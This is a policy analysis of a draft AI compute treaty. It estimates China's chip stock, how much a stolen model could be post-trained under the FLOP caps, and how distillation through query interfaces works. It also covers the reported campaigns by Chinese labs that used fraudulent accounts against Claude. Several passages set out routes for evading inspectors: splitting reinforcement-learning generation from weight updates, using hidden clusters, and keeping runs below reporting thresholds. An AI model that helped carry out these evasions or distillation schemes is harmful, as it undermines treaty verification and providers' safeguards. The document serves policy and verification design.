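The figures for China are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from how much AI people in China use, assuming that between 10% and 30% of the country's chips are working at any moment. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100s. Epoch AI also cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips, now China's largest source of AI computing power, may not match their real performance. An H100-equivalent measures only a chip's arithmetic speed, not its memory, which often limits inference.

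Even so, China has more than enough chips for most of the tasks in the table. At 10% of peak, 1.8 million H100-equivalents could run about 55 million agents with 32 billion active parameters, or about 6 million with 300 billion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 2.5 million of the smaller agents or 270,000 of the larger ones. The state would have to take these chips from their current users, but weapons and cyber work would need only a small fraction of them.

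A rival's success in automating research or serving an economy depends partly on how many copies of a model it can run. If China stole an American model, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies. The gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

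A hidden site could be much smaller than Horinger. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold about 0.6% of China's estimated stock, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, that is about the smallest size satellites can reliably detect. It could run 30,000 to 300,000 agents at 10% of peak, depending on the model.

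## Adapting a stolen model within the treaty's limits

A thief can run a stolen model unchanged, but may want to modify it, for example to add knowledge of a field or teach it to use new software. This requires post-training. The draft treaty bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP and requires states to report it above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues proposed a separate post-training limit because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think a limit could prevent large modifications. The same limit would apply to a stolen model.

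### How further training changes a model

The simpler method is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects tasks with good answers and trains the model to predict each next token of the answers, as in pre-training. The training program often works through the whole collection two or three times. The model learns to imitate the examples, so their quality matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only tasks and a way to score attempts at them. DeepSeek (2025) describes the version it used for R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering:

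1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running code against tests.
3. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the model can change in one step.
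5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do some of the time. If a model succeeds once in ten tries, about four in five groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, only about one group in 63 will.

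Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how an outside company can adapt a finished model. Cursor, which makes programming software, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters. It first trained the model on a large collection of text, mostly code, to add specialist knowledge, then used reinforcement learning in a copy of its own product, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web.

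Cursor also trained the model to handle tasks too long for its context window. The model summarized its progress and continued from the summaries. The reward for the final result also applied to the summaries, so the model learned to keep the information it would need later.

A thief could use the same methods on stolen weights. Further training can also weaken or remove a model's safety training.

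### The budget for fine-tuning

Training a model with 32 billion active parameters takes 6 × 32 billion, or 1.92 × 10^11, FLOP per token. The reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP therefore allows about 52 billion tokens of fine-tuning, and the ban threshold of 10^23 allows about 520 billion.

Both amounts are large for fine-tuning on examples. One of DeepSeek's collections had about 800,000 examples. If each were 5,000 tokens long and a developer trained on the collection three times, the total would be 12 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a quarter of the reporting threshold. Adding knowledge of a whole field takes more text, but 520 billion tokens is only about 3% of the 15 trillion that a developer might use in pre-training.

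A fixed amount of compute covers fewer tokens as models grow. 10^23 FLOP covers about 170 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and about 56 billion tokens for one with 300 billion.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster exempt from monitoring, would need about 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP at their 16-bit peak. At 40% of peak, they would need about half a year and would pass the reporting threshold after 18 days. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, also at 40% of peak, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, so the cap would restrain such a site only if inspectors found it.

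Memory also limits the small cluster. Standard training needs about 16 bytes per weight, because alongside each weight the program stores a more precise copy, the latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Sixteen H100s could train all the weights only if the operator kept most of this data in slower memory outside the chips.

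The operator could instead freeze the original weights and train small additions to them, called adapters. At 8 bits per weight, the frozen model would fit on the 16 chips, with some room for the adapters. Freezing the weights also reduces the computation to about 4 operations per active parameter for each token, because the program doesn't calculate corrections for the frozen weights. The budget of 10^23 operations would then cover about 780 billion tokens, although adapters may be less effective at teaching a model a lot of new material.

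A state that has stolen a model has a reason not to declare a training run on it. The technical body can ask for copies of models from declared runs, and it shares information about those runs with the United States and China. A state that declared a run on a stolen American model would therefore risk revealing the model to the US government. It would be safer keeping the run below 10^22 FLOP or training in secret.

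### Counting the attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it is trained on. Generating each token is inference and takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and the training update takes another 6. If inspectors count both, a model with 32 billion active parameters uses 8 × 32 billion, or 2.56 × 10^11, FLOP per token. The budget then falls from 520 billion tokens to about 390 billion.

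The draft treaty is unclear on whether the compute used to generate a model's attempts counts as training compute. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights, and its examples include reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns from games against itself. Both require the model to make attempts, so the natural reading is that the whole process counts.

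A state could argue that only the weight updates optimise the parameters. Generating an attempt doesn't change the weights, and the draft permits inference without a FLOP limit. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models makes this less clear, because it includes "data generation" but excludes methods that leave the parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

Developers already use separate chips for the two parts of reinforcement learning, generating attempts and updating the weights. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Cursor generated attempts at several sites in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, it sent the changes in the weights through ordinary cloud storage. The compressed changes took up only a few gigabytes for a model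 with a trillion weights. An operator could therefore report the generating sites as inference and the training site as a much smaller run.

Inspectors might notice that the weights at a site generating text kept changing, which doesn't happen in ordinary inference. They would have more trouble detecting rejection sampling, which DeepSeek used between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a program keeps the good ones, and the developer later fine-tunes the model on those. The weights don't have to change while the model is writing, and the fine-tuning could happen weeks later at another site.

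The table shows how much the counting rule matters for a model with 32 billion active parameters.

| What inspectors count | Cost per token learned from | Tokens within 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6 × active parameters | 520 billion |
| Updates and the attempts used in them | 8 × active parameters | 390 billion |
| The same, plus grading by a model of equal size | 10 × active parameters | 310 billion |
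| Updates and four attempts for each one used | 14 × active parameters | 220 billion |
| Updates and 100 attempts for each one used | 206 × active parameters | 15 billion |

Counting the attempts that the model learns from reduces the budget by only a quarter, which is small for a cap set in powers of ten. Discarded attempts matter much more, because if a state generates 100 attempts for each one it keeps, a rule that counts only updates misses 97% of the computing. To close this gap, a treaty would have to count every attempt generated for training, including discarded ones. Inspectors would then need records from the generating sites, because the training data contains only the kept attempts.

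Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, gave small models a fixed compute budget and varied the shares used for writing attempts, grading them and updating the model. For a model with 3 billion parameters and simple automatic scoring, the training score was highest when updates took about 72% of the compute, close to the rule of thumb's 75%. When a second, larger model graded each step of the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44%. A rule that counted only updates would have missed more than half the compute in that case. Wilhelm and Kao used adapters and only two attempts per question, so the shares could be quite different in a large run.

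Writing the tokens also takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. If the 16 H100s ran at 10% of peak when writing and 40% when updating, the 390 billion tokens would take about 183 days to write and 137 to train on. A state might therefore write the tokens on declared chips, where it has plenty of capacity, and keep its hidden cluster for the updates.

### What post-training has delivered

DeepSeek's published figures give the clearest example of how much reinforcement learning can achieve with little computing power. The company first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 101,000 hours of H800 chip time. Preparing the training examples for the final R1 model and training it brought the total to 147,000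 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

R1-Zero's training probably fell within the 10^23 cap. It took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. If the average attempt was 8,000 tokens long, the model learned from about 43 billion tokens. At 8 × 37 billion FLOP per token, that is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Khatri and colleagues give a higher figure, 3.75% of the compute for V3's pre-training, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But this percentage appears to be based on hours of chip time, and chips do less arithmetic per hour when generating attempts. The true figure is probably between the two.

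A thief could not expect the same improvement from a stolen frontier model, because its owner has already done a lot of reinforcement learning on it, whereas R1-Zero started from a model that had had none. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

Khatri and colleagues also found that the gains level off. Their formula for the score after using an amount of compute C is:

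score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. B was about 2 for their best method, so a developer gets 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half.

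If the owner has already reached four times C_mid, a thief who continues with the same method and tasks can gain only the last 6%. A better method can raise the ceiling. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer attempts also raised it, but each attempt used more of the budget.

Starting with a strong model does help the thief. Khatri and colleagues' larger model passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, although the advantage of size shrank at the top of the range.

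The quality of pre-training matters as well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess, where they could control all the data and check every move. Before the gains levelled off, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score by about the same amount, and that amount was larger for models with more pre-training. A test with a mathematics model gave the same result. A state would therefore probably gain more by using 10^23 FLOP to adapt a stolen frontier model than to adapt a weaker model of its own.

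Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it can already do. In the chess study, larger models became much better at solving a puzzle on the first try but hardly any better at solving it at least once in 16 tries, which suggests greater reliability. But on hard puzzles, the model sometimes learned to make correct moves that it had almost never made before training. Cursor found that its model improved on both measures. If the main effect is reliability, a thief could get some of the same benefit without training by running the stolen model many times and checking the answers.

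Cursor's results also show how much more a larger budget can do. The table compares Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, the model it started from.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, programming tasks from Cursor's own engineers | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks on a computer's command line | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, mostly isolated bug fixes | 65.1% in Cursor's test, 73.0% reported by Kimi's developer | 73.7% |

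The largest gain was on the test most like the training, and on the bug fixes Composer 2 barely beat the score Kimi's developer had reported. Cursor also used far more compute than the draft allows. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that the original model accounted for only about a quarter of the total training compute. If Kimi K2.5 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as a model of its size would when trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Cursor used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 90 times the post-training limit.

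Cursor later used the same method for Composer 2.5, again starting from Kimi K2.5. The new model ranked third on an independent index of programming agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So post-training can bring an older model close to the frontier in one field, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done this with 10^23 FLOP.

### How far the budget could take a stolen model

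With 10^23 FLOP, a state could probably turn a stolen frontier model into a better specialist. It could add knowledge of a field, train the model to use the state's own software, and improve it at tasks that a program can score. The gains would be largest in areas where the original developer had done little training, perhaps because the work had no commercial value. They would be smaller in mathematics and programming, where AI companies already concentrate their efforts.

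Long tasks would use up the budget quickly. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, 390 billion tokens is enough for 39 million attempts of 10,000 tokens, about seven times as many as R1-Zero made. If each attempt took a million tokens, as it might for an agent working on a large program, the budget would cover only 390,000 attempts, or about 24,000 tasks at 16 attempts each. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, it would cover only about 2,600 tasks.

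Many valuable tasks are also hard to score automatically. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the final R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero. When DeepSeek used another model to score how helpful the answers were, R1 learned to get higher scores but became worse at programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. A state that wanted help with laboratory work would have a similar problem, because testing an answer would require an experiment that may take weeks.

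Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to add facts. R1 and R1-Zero both scored about 30% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure factual knowledge, even though R1 was far better at following instructions. To add facts, the state would have to fine-tune the model on new text, which would use part of the same compute budget.

The cap would make it hard for a thief to keep up with an owner that was free to continue training. Even Cursor, with one product and one main field, appears to have used many times the permitted compute. If the treaty bound the owner too, the stolen copy would fall behind much more slowly.

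These estimates assume today's methods. Scher and colleagues warn that a discovery that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference could endanger the agreement with little notice. Algorithmic progress may also be faster than threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold. If post-training needed only a tenth as much compute, a state could get the benefit of today's 10^23 FLOP without reaching the reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s could do this post-training in less than three weeks at 40% of peak, if the model fitted in their memory.

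## How a model is distilled through its query interface

An imitator that can't steal a rival's weights can spend a similar post-training budget training its own model on the rival's answers. Distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying the company's Claude models, but also says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

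### From prompts to a trained student

The imitator usually works in rounds:

1. It writes prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as finding faults in code.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards refusals, duplicates and wrong answers, for example by running the teacher's code against tests.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and answers.
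5. It compares the student with the teacher on questions it held back, then writes new prompts where the student is weak.

The choice of prompts largely determines what the student learns. The campaigns that Anthropic describes concentrated on programming, software tool use and long tasks. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The prompt looks harmless by itself, but Anthropic received tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Imitators also ask the model to write new tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a large and varied supply of tasks.

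Filtering can also protect the student from sabotage. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to find out whether the teacher's owner is interfering with them.

### Matching probabilities and matching text

Geoffrey Hinton and others formally introduced distillation in 2015, as Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts. In the classical method, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A model first gives each token a raw score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

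probability of token i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all tokens j

T is the "temperature". A higher T makes the probabilities more even, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. If p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i the student's, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −sum of p_i × log(q_i) over all tokens i

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer in the training data.

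Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a fever and a", and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Loss if the student sees only this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| rash | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| headache | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.20 |

At T = 1, the classical loss is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20, or about 1.02. If the student copied the teacher's probabilities exactly, the loss would be 0.90, the lowest possible value. Each training step adjusts the student to give more weight to "rash" and less to "headache".

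Most query interfaces return only text, although some also give probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens. An imitator with only text sees one word, say "cough", and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. The student learns to make "cough" more likely, but it doesn't learn how the teacher ranked the other two words. Over many samples of the same sentence, the average text loss would equal the classical loss, so both methods train the student toward the same probabilities. But an imitator rarely sees the same sentence often enough, so text is a noisier and less efficient source of information.

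Text has the practical advantage that the student can divide it into tokens in its own way, whereas the classical loss works directly only if both models use the same set of tokens. A thief who has the teacher's weights can calculate all the probabilities and could use them to train a smaller model that runs on fewer chips.

Some researchers reserve the word "distillation" for the classical method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the broader use inaccurate, and Fudan University cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's preference for the term "synthetic data". Governments and companies generally use the word for both.

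### Using the teacher as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the teacher can also score the student's attempts against a list of criteria. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

Grading by the teacher helps with tasks that no program can check, such as judging whether a legal argument is sound. It also lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which may not appear in the teacher's answers. The teacher's owner supplies the computing power for grading, so this work doesn't run on the imitator's chips.

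The number of queries limits this method. Anthropic attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Even if every exchange had graded one attempt, they would have covered only about 3% of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, or about 9,400 questions at 16 attempts each. An imitator with so few grades would do better to train its own grading model on them and use that model for the rest of the run.

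### When the provider hides the reasoning

Owners of models that reason at length often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. An imitator then gets the teacher model's answer without the steps behind it, which for a hard maths problem may mean a few words instead of several thousand. The student model can learn to repeat that answer but learns little about how to solve other problems.

Imitators try to recover the missing reasoning steps. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. An explanation written afterwards may leave out the false starts and corrections that a student model needs in its training data, and it may not match how the original model reached the answer.

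If a model's reasoning is hidden, an imitator can still use its final answers to check a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, but the student has to generate the reasoning itself. This moves some of the computing back to the imitator, where a treaty could count it.

### The computing bill

Training on the teacher's text costs the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with its collection of 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at about 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that collection takes:

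6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = about 8 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22. The 16 H100s that the draft exempts from monitoring would finish in about a day and a half at 40% of peak. Standard training needs about 512 gigabytes of memory if the student uses all its weights for every token, well within the cluster's 1,280.

Training once on a collection of 100 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 35 days on the same chips. That exceeds the reporting threshold but is only a fifth of the post-training limit. Three passes would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is still within the limit.

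Getting answers from the teacher also takes modest amounts of compute and money. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to write 4 billion tokens, not counting the compute used to read the prompts. If its owner charged $25 per million tokens, those 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000, and 100 billion would cost $2.5 million. The three American agencies say Chinese companies reduced such costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

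### Where the student comes from

These figures leave out most of the computing needed for a useful student. Four billion tokens can teach a model a way of working, but pre-training must already have taught it the language, facts and programming skills it needs to follow the examples. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 4,000 times as much as the distillation and nearly three times the draft treaty's limit for any training run.

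Whether the distillation is legal under the draft treaty depends on where the student model came from. A model that predates the treaty is the easiest choice. DeepSeek's students included Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained. Under the treaty, an imitator that also started from an existing model could keep the further training below 10^22 FLOP, which would comply with the compute thresholds and leave it nothing to report.

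The imitator could also pre-train a student after the treaty takes effect, with the inspectors' approval. At 10^24 FLOP, a model with 32 billion active parameters could train on roughly 5.2 trillion tokens, about a third of the 15 trillion above. The student would probably be weaker than the best older models, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

If the student model was pre-trained in a secret run above the cap, that run was the violation, and it would have been much harder to hide than the distillation. Inspectors who found the finished student would need to establish which model it started from, because the final fine-tuning alone could look legal.

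### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

Anthropic said on 23 February 2026, in its first detailed report on distillation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of ordinary customers.

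Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence" using internet addresses, account data and similar technical evidence, some of which other companies corroborated. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

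That month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models, according to the American law and policy journal Just Security.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic's figure was more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At that peak rate, Alibaba could have collected in less than seven hours as many examples as DeepSeek used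 for its smaller models. Anthropic was by then accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to WDEZ.

Nobody has published the number of tokens in these exchanges. Epoch AI uses Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 per exchange. The table shows the compute needed, at that length, to train a 32-billion-parameter student once on all the text from each campaign.

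| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 7 × 10^21 FLOP |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added. Only the larger total exceeds the draft's post-training limit. The real training runs were probably smaller, because agents often resend the whole conversation with every request, which counts the same text many times, and filtering removes still more text. The American agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which could mean closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. If so, every figure in the last two columns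 would fall by a factor of ten, and MiniMax's campaign would fall below the reporting threshold.

The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. The American think tank SCSP, which shares Anthropic's concern about distillation, points out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts.

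### The American advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI said in their advisory of 8 September 2026 that distillation was the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They also listed the American models that several of these companies had allegedly copied. They alleged, for example, that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, but they did not allege that it directed them.

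Some of the dates don't fit. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but most of the listed teachers came out later:

| Listed teacher | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
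| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, because DeepSeek updated both during 2025. The list still can't show how DeepSeek made the original R1, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of that year. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither was built to reason at length before answering, the ability that made R1 stand out.

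These errors weaken the agencies' argument about cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the data obtained by distillation, but that figure is for the original V3, which came out before most of the listed teacher models existed. The errors don't clear DeepSeek of distillation, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their own accusations.

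Timing also matters in Moonshot's case. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. The agencies later repeated the claim and said the data had gone into Moonshot's Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

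Fifteen days is too short to research and train such a model from scratch, but it could be enough to collect answers and add a last round of fine-tuning to a nearly finished model, especially if Moonshot could switch teachers as fast as MiniMax did. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence for the claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, mentions one distillation case that involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. That makes the allegation more plausible but does not show how much the data contributed to K3.

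### The replies from China

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. Stan notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) that the ministry did not address any of the claims about individual companies.

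Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller answer from the commerce ministry. The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

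Fudan University also accuses the United States of double standards, citing Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that American universities trained on text from OpenAI's GPT models. Both are fair examples of distillation, though on a far smaller scale. Its other example, Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5, is weaker, because Cursor started from Moonshot's published weights and did not need to imitate the model's answers. Fudan University also argues that distillation cannot supply advances in model design, such as DeepSeek's method for compressing a model's working memory.

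The law does little to settle the dispute. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The companies mainly complain that the imitators used false accounts and broke the terms of service. A treaty that restricted distillation would need its own definition, because chip monitoring cannot show whether a developer training on another model's answers has permission from that model's owner.

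## How much capability distillation delivers

A student model can come close to its teacher on the tasks its training covered, but it usually falls further behind on everything else. How far it falls behind depends largely on its size. A copy that takes little compute to train but works in only a few fields is a smaller loophole in a compute cap than one that takes equally little compute and reproduces all of the teacher's abilities.

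### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

DeepSeek ran one of the clearest tests in January 2025, when it fine-tuned several smaller models on examples from R1. Epoch AI compares R1 with four of these models, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME is the school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
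|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. The 32-billion-parameter student keeps about 80% of the teacher's lead over guessing. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps about 19%. Its raw score is nearly half the teacher's, which overstates how much capability it retains.

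Scores also fall faster as the student gets smaller. Going from 32 billion parameters to 14 billion lowers the GPQA score by 3 points, while going from 7 billion to 1.5 billion lowers it by 15. A very small model can apparently learn the methods for routine maths problems, but it can store few scientific facts and makes more mistakes in long chains of reasoning.

The experiment is old for this field, and it was an easy case for distillation because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could give the students the teacher's full reasoning. An imitator of a closed model usually lacks that reasoning.

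### Experiments from 2026

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tests something closer to the imitator's situation. It trained a Meta model with 3 billion parameters on text from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Meta model's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On the harder MATH problems, the commercial models' text raised the score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, not much better than the 11% from questions and answers alone. The starting scores are so low that part of the gain may come from learning to set out an answer in the expected form. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a provider that shows only summaries slows an imitator down but doesn't stop it.

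Much of the other recent research concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answer and the teacher model gives its probabilities for each next token. The student therefore gets corrections on its own mistakes. Because this method needs the teacher's probabilities, it is better suited to a thief or anyone who downloads an open-weight model than to an imitator using a query interface.

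Even this better-informed method has limits. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using three sets of maths problems. On tests similar to the training problems, the student reached 99% of the teacher's score. On harder competition problems, it scored about 3 points lower than before distillation, although the teacher was good at them.

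*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found two limits on distillation in experiments with small students. First, a student's single-attempt success rate after distillation never reached the rate it had achieved before distillation with many attempts at each problem. Most of the gain came from problems it could already solve some of the time. Second, students stayed below the teacher's score, and smaller students fell further short.

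A stronger teacher doesn't always help, either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with broadly similar scores and found that the student learned more from the one whose way of reasoning was closer to its own. In pre-training, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that students improved on later tasks even with teachers smaller than themselves, and that the largest teacher did not always produce the largest gain. If these results hold for frontier models, cutting off access to the best model would hinder an imitator less than one might expect, because a good open-weight model could serve as the teacher.

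### The saving in computing power

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distillation could let a developer get close to a frontier model's general abilities with several times less computing power. Epoch called the evidence patchy and the estimate weak.

Part of the evidence comes from the student models distilled from R1. Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would need to match their scores. It would need several times as much on GPQA and a hundred or more times as much on MATH. Such a wide difference suggests that neither figure measures the saving for general ability.

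Two other cases cover more kinds of task:

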